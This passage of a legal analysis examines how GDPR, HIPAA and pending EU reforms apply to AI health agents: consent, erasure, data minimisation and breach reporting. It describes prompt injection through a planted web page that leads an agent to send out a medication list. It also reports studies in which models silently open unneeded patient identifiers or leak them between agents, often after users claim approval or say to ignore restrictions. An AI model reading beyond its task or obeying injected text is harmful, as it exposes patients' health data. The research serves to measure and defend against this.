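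Opinion 28/2024 did not analyse the Article 9 exceptions, so it leaves out the most important question about training on health conversations. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on 7 July, partly fill this gap. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) says they build on the 2024 opinion and cover private organisations that scrape data themselves, hire others to do it, or train on existing scraped collections. The public could comment until 30 October.

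Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) reports that, under the EDPB's draft guidelines, scraping some health data by accident is not automatically unlawful if the company has real safeguards before, during and after training. Applying the same approach to chat logs would be risky because a chatbot company, unlike most scrapers, is in daily contact with the people whose data it collects and can ask for their consent.

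Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addressed agents more directly in its February 2026 guidance, which Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, describes as the first so detailed from a European authority. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the AEPD treats an agent as a way of processing data, not as a separate technology with its own rules. A hospital that gives an existing chatbot memory and a booking tool would therefore need to review its compliance again, even if the underlying model stays the same. The EDPB has also been working with the European Commission on guidelines about how data protection law fits with the EU's AI Act. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised these guidelines for 2026.

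### Erasure from agent memory and trained models

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, including when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The company must respond within a month, or up to three months for complex requests. It must also tell organisations that received the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

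An erasure request should cover memory entries and search indexes as well as the chat, as under Washington's My Health My Data Act. A saved entry such as "avoid drugs that interact with HIV treatment" reveals the diagnosis without using any of the patient's words. The company may be able to keep a limited safety log if it needs it for a legal claim, and a hospital can refuse to erase records that national law requires it to keep.

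The right to erasure is harder to apply to trained models. It does not cover an anonymous model, but if the model is not anonymous, the patient may have a valid request that the company cannot easily fulfil, because no single parameter contains the message about HIV. The company could train the model again without the conversation, which is expensive, or adjust the model to try to remove the conversation's influence. It could also filter the model's answers, but this would hide the information without removing it.

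Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) notes that the EDPB acknowledges in its draft guidelines that current techniques cannot easily make a model unlearn what it has learned. The article argues that the EDPB did not always adjust its requirements to match. This criticism is fair if regulators demand perfect removal. The difficulty of unlearning is also a good reason to keep health conversations out of training, since the company can still control them before then.

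### Impact assessments and transfers outside the EU

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The GDPR expressly includes large-scale processing of special-category data, so a hospital's portal agent and a popular consumer agent would both normally need an assessment. A single doctor's ordinary patient records do not count as large-scale. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For version C, it should cover the risk that a planted web page makes the agent send out a medication list. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult its data protection authority before going ahead.

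Sending data outside the EU requires further protection. The European Commission has decided that US companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework offer adequate protection. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, though the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements. Companies can also use standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the Commission, after checking whether the destination country's laws would undermine them.

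The GDPR's transfer rules apply when a hospital in Lyon sends transcripts to a model provider in California, but they may not apply when a patient in Lyon types directly into a California company's service. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on transfers, people who give their own data directly to a foreign company are not making a transfer in the legal sense. The company still has to follow the rest of the GDPR if it offers its service in the EU. If it contracts with users through an Irish subsidiary, the transfer rules apply when the subsidiary sends the conversations to California.

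### The Italian decisions on OpenAI and Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to take major action over an AI chatbot. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts that it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, after a bug on 20 March. The Garante suspended the ban in April, when OpenAI agreed to cooperate. In November 2024, it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

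The Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began processing personal data. It also objected to the company's privacy notice, its lack of age checks and its failure to report a breach to the authority. The violations listed in the court's judgment do not include Article 9, so the case would not have decided how the rules apply to health conversations even if the court had upheld the fine.

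The Rome civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect several member states. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, before the Garante reached its final decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge held that it should have transferred the case to Ireland.

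PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The annulment therefore does not establish that OpenAI's training was lawful. It also means the Garante's reasoning has little weight as a precedent.

The Garante's other decision concerned Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Its US maker, Luka, promoted it as a way to improve emotional well-being. The Garante blocked Replika in Italy in February 2023, citing risks to children and vulnerable people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis for processing personal data, giving users an inadequate privacy notice and having no effective age checks. It opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

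There appears to be no reported court ruling on an appeal against the Replika fine. The argument that succeeded for OpenAI would help Luka only if Luka had a main establishment elsewhere in the EU before the Garante decided. The Replika decision is a useful warning for companies whose products invite people to talk about loneliness or anxiety, but the Garante did not explain in it what valid Article 9 consent for such conversations would look like.

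### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its changes to the AI Act are already law, but its changes to the GDPR are not. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. The table shows the changes that matter most for health conversations.

| Subject | Current GDPR | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
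|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identified or identifiable person | Information is not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Keeps the current definition, but pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person |
| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI | Possible, but disputed for training | Confirmed in a new Article 88c | Confirmed in a new Article 88 bis, with a right to object |
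| Health data in AI training sets | Needs an existing Article 9 exception | New exception for residual data | New exception for data collected incidentally, which the company must delete or, if it cannot, keep from reaching outputs or third parties |

*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission based its new definition on the Court's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The Court held that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, are not always personal data for everyone. Under the Commission's text, if a hospital replaced the names in its transcripts with codes and gave the transcripts to a research company without the key, the company might not have to follow the GDPR when using them. But conversations often identify people without naming them, as the ferry skipper's message to the hospital's agent does, so withholding the key may not be enough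 to take the transcripts outside the GDPR.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026) reports that his office and the EDPB had adopted a joint opinion in February that supported simplification but raised several concerns. The Council left the existing definition unchanged and put a more limited rule in a new Article 25a. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that processors would always remain under the GDPR, so a hospital's AI vendor would still be covered even if the hospital kept the key needed to identify patients.

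In April, member states opposed Article 88c, the clause on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Denmark complained that removing it left little real simplification for AI (Council of the EU (2026), *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*). By October, the clause was back as Article 88 bis. Spain had wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology (Ströbele Romero (2026), *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text (Rudl (2026), *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

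Critics consider Article 88 bis far too generous. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI, including decades-old chats, automatically lawful. The group says the Council's safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. In November, a coalition including the French human rights league urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026)).

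KIberblick, by contrast, explains that under the clause companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the legal basis includes that test. "Automatically" therefore seems too strong. But noyb has a good point about who has to act. If a company doesn't need consent, patients who object to training must know that it is happening and find the right form, instead of being asked first.

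For health data, the new exception matters more than Article 88 bis, because legitimate interests are a basis under Article 6 and do not lift the Article 9 prohibition. A company that sells a health agent and deliberately collects health conversations could hardly call them incidental. The maker of a general chatbot would have a better argument, but still a difficult one. So many people ask ChatGPT about their health, for example, that health data in its chat logs are predictable. The final text should make clear whether the exception covers a company's own chat logs or only data that unintentionally end up in training sets from other sources.

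Parliament has not adopted a position. Its lead negotiators presented a first draft in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), and other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. The two negotiators disagree about the basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said at a consumer group's event that she would not compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right EPP group, wants "a real deregulation agenda" (Ströbele Romero) and believes Europe will not produce leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

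Parliament planned to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. The date now looks doubtful because in December *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split within the EPP had paused talks in Parliament. Until the institutions agree, companies have to follow the current GDPR.

### Differences in the United Kingdom

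The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with almost the same definition of health data and the same general prohibition. Its Data Protection Act 2018 adds detailed conditions for some of the exceptions, including healthcare. The Digital Omnibus would not apply in the UK. Neither the EDPB's opinions nor Court of Justice rulings made after 2020 bind UK courts, although judges may take those rulings into account.

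EU Court of Justice judgments made after 2020 do not bind UK courts. This could matter for inferences, because the Lithuanian, Meta and Lindenapotheke judgments all came after that date. Guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has placed more weight than those judgments on how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. A chatbot company that stores a question about antidepressants without analysing it may therefore have a stronger argument in the UK than in the EU that the question is not special-category data.

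### Version C of the running example

In version C, the patient's message and the uploaded lab report are clearly special-category data, and the company is the controller. Its contract with the patient can provide the Article 6 basis for answering the question, but the company also needs the patient's explicit consent under Article 9, because no health professional is responsible for the conversation and the patient has not made it public. If the patient only accepted general terms when signing up, the company probably processed the data unlawfully even to answer the question about the antidepressant.

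If the patient ticks only the first box on the hypothetical consent screen, the agent may check the drug interaction, but it may not save "takes HIV medication" for later chats, and the company may not train on the message. Booking an appointment is a separate purpose, so the agent should ask the patient before sending any health information to the clinic.

If an agent reads a web page planted by an attacker and as a result sends a patient's medication list to a stranger, the patient's consent does not cover that disclosure. The GDPR requires the controller to protect data with security appropriate to the risk, and this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is a known risk for any agent that reads web pages. A successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but the controller would have to show that its measures were appropriate.

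The patient could also claim compensation, which a patient in version B may be unable to do. Article 82 of the GDPR covers distress as well as financial loss, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse after a leak can be enough. The patient would have to prove that they suffered the harm and that the company's violation caused it. They could also complain to their national authority, but if the company's main EU establishment is in Ireland, the Irish authority would normally lead the investigation.

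## How much an agent may read and share for a task

An organisation can have a lawful reason to use a patient's data and still break the law by using too much of it. To check whether an antidepressant is safe with HIV drugs, an agent needs the patient's medication list and probably some test results, but not their home address or insurance number. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard limits this kind of excess. The GDPR has a broader principle, data minimisation, and also limits how long an organisation may keep data.

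### The minimum necessary standard

Section 164.502(b) of the HIPAA rules requires a covered entity to make "reasonable efforts" to limit PHI to the minimum needed for its purpose. The standard applies when the entity uses PHI internally, discloses it to outsiders or requests it from another covered entity. Since 2013 it has also applied directly to business associates. According to HHS's guidance page *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, organisations must improve their safeguards as needed to limit "unnecessary or inappropriate access" as well as disclosure.

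A hospital decides in advance which kinds of staff need PHI for internal uses, which categories of PHI they need and under what conditions. HHS lets a hospital give doctors and nurses access to the entire record if a written policy justifies it, and does not require anyone to review each use.

A hospital can set a standard protocol for routine disclosures, such as insurance claims, but HHS requires it to review non-routine disclosures individually. An agent that writes a new message for every request doesn't fit clearly into either group. The hospital could treat all appointment bookings as routine and share only a name and a time, but it would then need some way to stop the agent from adding details such as "depression, HIV positive".

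A hospital may sometimes rely on the requester's judgement of how much information is necessary, for instance when a public official asks, but only if that reliance is reasonable. Reliance would be harder to defend if another organisation's agent kept asking for whole charts to answer small questions.

### What the treatment exception leaves out

According to Bricker Graydon, the standard's exceptions include disclosures to the patient, disclosures the patient has authorised and those the law requires. The most important exception for hospitals covers "Disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). HHS left those words unchanged when it revised the rules in 2013.

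The treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not mention uses. The omission looks deliberate, because the next two exceptions, for patients and for authorisations, both begin "Uses or disclosures". HIPAA defines use to include examining information within the organisation that holds it. When a hospital's agent opens one of the hospital's own charts, it is therefore using PHI, and the standard applies even if the purpose is treatment.

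The table applies these exceptions to version A, the hospital's portal agent.

| What the agent does | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|
| Opens the patient's chart at its own hospital | Yes, because this is an internal use |
| Requests another hospital's records to check the prescription | Probably not, because it is making a provider's request for treatment |
| Sends a psychiatrist a summary for a referral | No, because the recipient is a provider treating the patient |
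| Shows the patient their own medication list | No, because disclosures to the patient are exempt |
| Sends the prompt to the model provider | Yes, because a model company is not a healthcare provider |
| Sends an insurer the facts behind an MRI request | Yes, because the purpose is payment |

In practice, the first row may restrict a hospital very little. If the hospital can let every doctor open the entire record, it might write the same policy for its agent. But it has to justify that policy, and the usual justification for doctors is that they cannot predict which part of a patient's history will matter. The agent in version A checks prescriptions and books appointments, and that justification applies only to checking prescriptions.

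### Whether the November 2026 amendments widened the exceptions

The November amendments widened the list of people who may receive PHI. Gayed reports that a new section, 164.506(c)(6), lets covered entities disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies to coordinate an individual's care. In his example, a patient with diabetes keeps missing appointments because of a housing problem, and the insurer's care manager needs to talk to a housing agency.

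A permitted disclosure can still be subject to the minimum necessary standard. The treatment exception would not cover a disclosure to a housing agency, because the agency is not a healthcare provider. An AI agent arranging housing help for a patient could tell the housing agency that unstable housing is disrupting the patient's medical care, but would rarely need to name the illness. The vendor's contract would also have to allow the disclosure. Pennic notes that HHS has given organisations extra time to amend qualifying business associate agreements.

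It is less certain whether HHS widened the exceptions themselves. In January 2021 it proposed lifting the standard when a provider or health plan receives or requests PHI to coordinate an individual patient's care. The change would have mattered most for health plans, since providers already have the treatment exception, and it would not have exempted disclosures to a housing agency. In a letter to Congress about the final rule, GAO says HHS aimed to promote "essential sharing" for care coordination, but that does not show that the rule added this exception. Hospitals and insurers should confirm the amended wording of section 164.502(b) before letting an agent rely on the proposed exception.

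### Data minimisation and storage limitation

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This rule, called data minimisation, covers every kind of processing, including collection, storage and internal access, and has no exception for treatment. The difference from HIPAA may be smaller in practice, because treating a patient can require reading a great deal. But a hospital in Lyon must be able to show that the reading was necessary, while a hospital in Ohio that requests a whole chart from another provider to treat someone does not have to.

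Article 25 applies the principle to product design. By default, a controller may process only the data that each specific purpose needs, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can access them. A consumer agent that reads a user's entire chat history before answering any question would be hard to reconcile with this rule. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in C-446/21 that Meta could not use all the personal data it held about someone for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. An agent's provider has a better argument than an advertiser, since old chats can improve the answer the user asked for, but the argument is weaker when those chats have little to do with the question, such as chats about HIV when the user asks about dinner.

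Under the storage limitation principle, also in Article 5, an organisation may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics. HIPAA has no equivalent rule.

Case C-77/21, decided in 2022, shows how storage limitation could apply to an agent's extra copies. A Hungarian internet provider, Digi, copied customer data into a test database after a server fault and forgot to delete it. More than a year later, a hacker accessed the copy. The EU Court of Justice held that Digi could create the database to test and correct errors, if that was compatible with the original purpose, but could not keep it after the work was finished. A company that copies patient conversations to investigate a fault in its agent would be in much the same position.

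Agent memory is harder because it exists to keep information for later. If the patient in version C consents to memory, "takes HIV medication" may stay useful for years, while "felt low since the spring" could be out of date by the following winter. Keeping both entries indefinitely because they might be useful would be hard to defend. The company could give each entry an expiry date or ask the patient from time to time whether it is still true.

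### Staff roles and decisions made at run time

Hospitals usually apply the minimum necessary standard through staff roles. This works reasonably well for a receptionist, whose job changes slowly and rarely requires reading psychiatric notes. But a portal agent may do the work of a pharmacist, a receptionist and a billing clerk within a few messages. If the hospital gives it one role broad enough for all three jobs, the agent can read the entire chart while booking an appointment.

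The GDPR creates a similar difficulty. A controller has to define its purposes and complete any impact assessment in advance. The controller can describe an agent's tools and general task at that stage, but the model doesn't choose which records to open until the conversation is under way.

Earlier kinds of automation also made the HIPAA minimum necessary standard harder to apply. *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025) describes questions that arose when software began sending reports to health departments directly from electronic records. But people can agree on which fields those reports will include before the software sends anything.

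An agent also sometimes can't tell whether a record is relevant without opening it. An old psychiatric note might mention that the patient reacted badly to an antidepressant, so a rule that kept the agent away from psychiatric notes could cause harm. Doctors face the same problem, but the time it takes to read discourages them from reading everything. An agent can open a hundred notes in seconds, so it can easily read the whole chart first, and doing so may seem thorough.

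### What agents open without needing to

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) measured how often models open identifying information that a task does not need in *Accessed, never disclosed*. They generated 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the names, telephone numbers and other identifiers with canaries, unique invented values that software can search for later. The models had three tools. One returned ten identifying fields, including the patient's name and social security number, and its description included an instruction to use it only when a task explicitly required such details. The other two returned clinical facts and laboratory results with the identifiers removed.

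Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers. These included a drug-interaction check like the one in the running example, assessing kidney function, and adjusting diabetes medication. The other four, such as looking up a record number, did. The researchers phrased each request in up to seven ways. One was a plain request, and the rest pressured the model, for instance by claiming an emergency or saying that someone had already approved every tool call. They also gave the models four levels of instruction, from an order to gather everything to a formal policy based on the minimum necessary standard.

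Each model completed 22,000 trials for every set of wordings. Three models went through five sets and two went through one, for a total of 374,000 trials. In each trial the model chose its tools, then wrote an answer from what they returned. The researchers counted a trial as silent access if the model opened the identifiers but included none in its answer. The table gives results for the five tasks that needed no identifiers. The first two columns exclude trials whose instructions told the model to gather everything.

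| Model | Opened identifiers | Silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 0.2% | About 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Roughly half of the unnecessary look-ups by the first three models left no trace in the answer. Under the strictest policy, the share was between 48 and 93 per cent. A hospital that checked only what its agent told patients would have missed these look-ups. Answers were about equally complete with and without the unnecessary look-ups, so they brought no clear benefit. However, the two AI models that scored the answers agreed only fairly well.

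Most of the requests were designed to make the agent overreach, so the averages do not measure how often a real hospital's agent would do so. With a plain request and no order to gather everything, the three weaker models opened identifiers in 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of trials. When the user claimed that the tool calls had been approved, the figure rose to 43 to 76 per cent. That is still a realistic worry, since hurried staff might well make such a claim.

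The experiment also provided identifiers through one tool and clinical facts through two others, whereas doctors' free-text notes in real charts mix them. The researchers decided which tasks needed identifiers without asking clinicians to check, and they did not test prompt injection.

Lee and colleagues say that judging each look-up separately is stricter than HIPAA, and describe their test as a rule that a hospital might adopt "rather than a legal test". Their reasons are that the standard exempts treatment and that hospitals apply it by role. The second reason is stronger, because the treatment exemption does not cover internal uses and so would not apply to an agent that opens its own hospital's chart.

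### What agents pass to each other and to tools

Many products divide a task among several agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent that verified details, then gave the patient an appointment confirmation containing no sensitive information.

To measure how often agents leak facts a task doesn't need, researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive facts, and two experts in the field judged that the task needed three of them. Five models each attempted every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which one agent coordinated the other. The researchers counted a leak whenever an unneeded fact appeared in the final answer, in a message between agents or in shared memory.

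Across 4,979 paired runs, splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final answer from 43.2 per cent of runs to 27.2 per cent. But messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8 per cent of runs, and in 87.1 per cent of the healthcare runs. In 41.7 per cent of all runs, an internal channel leaked but the final answer did not. The abstract describes this figure as the share of "violations" that output checks miss, which understates the problem, because output checks would miss about 60 per cent of the runs with any leak.

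In a smaller test of what agents sent to outside tools, agents included sensitive facts the tool did not need in 62 to 86 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Writing "depression, HIV positive" in a booking form is the same behaviour. It matters more legally than a message between two agents run by one vendor, because another company may receive the data.

The exact rates depend heavily on the setup. In separate attack-free tests of four popular frameworks for building such systems, messages between agents leaked in only 28 to 35 per cent of cases. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the main study's higher rate to attacks, but its runs without attacks also leaked at 69.3 per cent. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. The researchers counted any unneeded fact passed between agents as unauthorised, a stricter standard than HIPAA's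 requirement of reasonable efforts.

In *The Interlocutor Effect*, the same team (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) then tested whether models share more when the recipient is described as software. They gave four models the same data and privacy policy, and changed only the description of the recipient and the output format. In ordinary text, models disclosed protected details in 83.3 per cent of responses to a person and 94.8 per cent of responses to an agent. In healthcare the gap was wider, at 59 per cent for a person and 83 per cent for an agent. The rates were high because the requests were designed to extract information. A gentler version of the test produced leaks in only 12 per cent of responses.

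The overall gap almost disappeared when the models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that software commonly uses, although a gap of ten percentage points remained in healthcare. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 100 scenarios that added a human software engineer as a third recipient. It disclosed an average of 4.2 sensitive fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Models may therefore be less careful with anyone who seems technical. A follow-up test on Llama 3.3 70B did not confirm the effect.

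### Whether written policies and checks help

A hospital would probably respond to these problems first by writing a policy into the agent's instructions. For the three weaker models in *Accessed, never disclosed*, the strictest policy cut unnecessary look-ups to between 1.3 and 6.7 per cent of trials. All the remaining silent access came from requests in which the user told the model to ignore its restrictions, asked for the full record first or claimed approval. With Qwen3.6-Plus, the claim of approval still led to silent access in 38.2 per cent of trials.

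Stricter instructions can also stop an agent from reading information it needs. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, but when told to open them only if strictly necessary, it skipped 15.4 per cent of the look-ups its tasks required. A model that fails to verify a date of birth could give one patient another patient's results. A hospital would miss these skipped look-ups if it measured only unnecessary access.

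Instructions had a weaker effect in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 15 models on 81 scenarios, each containing a request that would break HIPAA or the GDPR if the model did as asked. The models failed 86 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when instructed to follow both laws. The researchers then retested the models that did better than 80 per cent with the instruction, this time disguising the requests, for example by giving them a well-meaning purpose. Even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, eventually failed 73 per cent of the scenarios.

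The two studies' results are not directly comparable. Pan and colleagues tested what models wrote, not which records they opened, and designed every scenario to induce a mistake, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers with 93 per cent accuracy. The models date from 2025 or earlier. In both studies, a written policy helped but failed when someone tried to get around it.

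Another approach is to check each look-up before the tool runs. Lee and colleagues tested three checks on 5,188 identifier look-ups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. The checker could see the request and the policy, but not the patient's identifiers. When DeepSeek checked its own proposals, it allowed 12 of 1,356 unnecessary look-ups and blocked 48 of 3,832 necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the unnecessary look-ups and blocked 22 of the necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task made no mistakes.

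These results are close to a best case, because the checks used the same definition of necessity that the researchers used to label the tasks. That is why the rule scored perfectly. A real hospital would first have to decide what each task needs, which is the difficult part. Using a second model also means sending the request to another system and perhaps another company.

Checking messages between agents can also reduce how many tasks they complete. In *AgentLeak*, a filter meant to remove unneeded facts reduced internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent in 120 scenarios. Task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly because the filter removed information that some agents needed.

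### Is unnecessary access a violation if nobody sees it?

A hospital employee who looks up a neighbour's record violates HIPAA even if they never tell anyone. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington paid $240,000 to settle HHS's allegations that 23 security guards had opened patients' records without a work reason. HIPAA counts examining information as a use, so an agent's unnecessary look-up could also violate the minimum necessary standard. The GDPR is more explicit, because its definition of processing includes retrieving and consulting data.

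The hospital could answer that the guards had no reason to open those records, while its agent was helping the patient whose record it opened. HIPAA requires reasonable efforts to limit the information used and does not require a review of each use. A nurse who opens the wrong page of the right patient's chart has hardly committed an offence, even though she remembers what she read. If the agent read the patient's address but left it out of its answer, and no person saw it, the patient may have suffered very little harm.

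An agent's look-up differs from a nurse's glance at a record because whatever the agent opens is copied to the model provider and possibly into several logs. Even if the agent's final answer omits the patient's social security number, another company may already have received it. Planted text can also make an agent send out information it has already read, so each unnecessary look-up increases the amount of data an attacker could steal.

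Under HIPAA, one excessive look-up probably isn't a violation if the hospital chose sensible permissions and kept to them. But if access logs show that an agent opens identifiers for every drug-interaction check and the hospital does nothing, it would struggle to argue that its efforts were reasonable, especially now that researchers have shown how to detect the problem. Under the GDPR, even a single unnecessary look-up can breach data minimisation, although a regulator would be more likely to act on a design that causes thousands of them.

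US regulators may eventually have to choose between judging an agent by its role and judging each look-up. S.3097, the Senate's health privacy bill, would direct HHS to address how the minimum necessary standard applies to AI. A role-based approach would be easy to follow but would permit much of the access that Lee and colleagues measured. If HHS judged each look-up, it would need to count both excessive look-ups and missed necessary ones as failures. Otherwise, companies could comply by building agents that fail to check whose record they are reading.

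## What counts as a reportable breach

A reportable breach is an incident that an organisation must by law report to a regulator, to the people affected, or to both. Not all misuse of patient data qualifies. HIPAA, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule and the GDPR define these breaches differently, so the law that applies to an agent affects whether its operator must report a leak and how quickly.

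### The three definitions

Under HIPAA, section 164.402 of eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* defines a breach as any acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that "compromises the security or privacy" of the information. HHS presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach unless the hospital or its vendor shows a low probability that the PHI has been compromised.

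The Health Breach Notification Rule, which binds makers of personal health records outside HIPAA, uses a different test. Under section 318.2, a breach is the acquisition of identifiable health information in a personal health record without the person's authorisation. Under the rule's text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, anyone who had unauthorised access to the information is presumed to have acquired it. The company can rebut this only with reliable evidence that nobody acquired the information or could reasonably have acquired it. In commentary on the original 2009 Rule, the FTC gave the example of a company that recovers a lost laptop, examines it and finds that nobody opened the files.

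Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Under Article 33, the controller must report a breach to its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected, under Article 34, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

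| | HIPAA | Health Breach Notification Rule | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Acquisition, access, use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule does not permit | Acquisition without the person's authorisation | Breach of security leading to loss, destruction, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure or access |
| Presumption | An impermissible use or disclosure is a breach | Unauthorised access is acquisition | None, but the controller must document every breach |
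| Risk test | Low probability that the PHI has been compromised | None | Authority: unless a risk is unlikely. Individuals: if a high risk is likely |
| Who must be told | Individuals and HHS; the media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state | Individuals and the FTC; the media if it affects 500 or more residents of a state | The authority; individuals if the risk is high |
| Deadline | No unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days from discovery. For breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, HHS can be told up to 60 days after the year ends | The same, with the FTC in place of HHS | Authority: 72 hours from awareness, where feasible. Individuals: no undue delay |
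| Encryption | No notice if it meets HHS guidance and the key is safe | The same | Usually no notice to individuals, and often none to the authority |

The GDPR covers some incidents that the US definitions leave out. If a security failure lets someone delete a patient's allergy record from an agent's memory, that is a breach under the GDPR even if nobody outside the company saw the record. Neither US definition mentions loss or alteration, although the same failure could violate HIPAA's Security Rule.

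Encryption is less useful against a leaking agent than against a stolen laptop. The software decrypts the patient's record before putting it in the prompt because the model can't read encrypted text. If the agent then sends the text to the wrong person, the hospital cannot avoid notification on the grounds that its database was encrypted. Similarly, HHS's 2016 ransomware guidance says that data on an encrypted laptop may count as unsecured once a user has logged in and the laptop decrypts files automatically.

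### HIPAA's four-factor assessment

HHS originally required hospitals to report an incident only if it posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. In 2013 it decided that this test was too subjective and adopted the current presumption. To rebut the presumption, a hospital must assess at least four factors. The table gives facts that would affect the assessment if a fault made the hospital's agent in version A show the patient's medication list to someone else.

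| Factor | Supports a low probability of compromise | Supports notification |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and extent of the PHI, including identifiers and the likelihood of re-identification | The list contains two common drugs and no name | The list contains HIV drugs and the patient's name |
| Who used or received it | A doctor at another hospital, who must also protect PHI | The patient's neighbour |
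| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | Logs show that the page never loaded | The neighbour rings the hospital about it |
| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | The recipient gives a credible written assurance that they have deleted it | The hospital cannot trace the recipient |

The rule provides no scores for the factors and no method for combining them. It also doesn't define "compromised", so two hospitals could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same incident. However, if the neighbour has read a list with the patient's name on it, a promise to delete the list does little to help, because the neighbour can still remember that the patient has HIV.

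Section 164.414 puts the burden of proof on the hospital or vendor, so logs matter a great deal. A record that the page failed to load is good evidence that nobody viewed the list. If the vendor keeps no record of what the agent displayed, the hospital will have trouble proving that nobody saw the list. A hospital can also skip the assessment and notify the patient.

### HIPAA's three exceptions

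Some impermissible uses and disclosures are not breaches, so they do not need the four-factor assessment. HHS explains in commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* that Congress wrote these exceptions into the 2009 Act that created the duty to notify.

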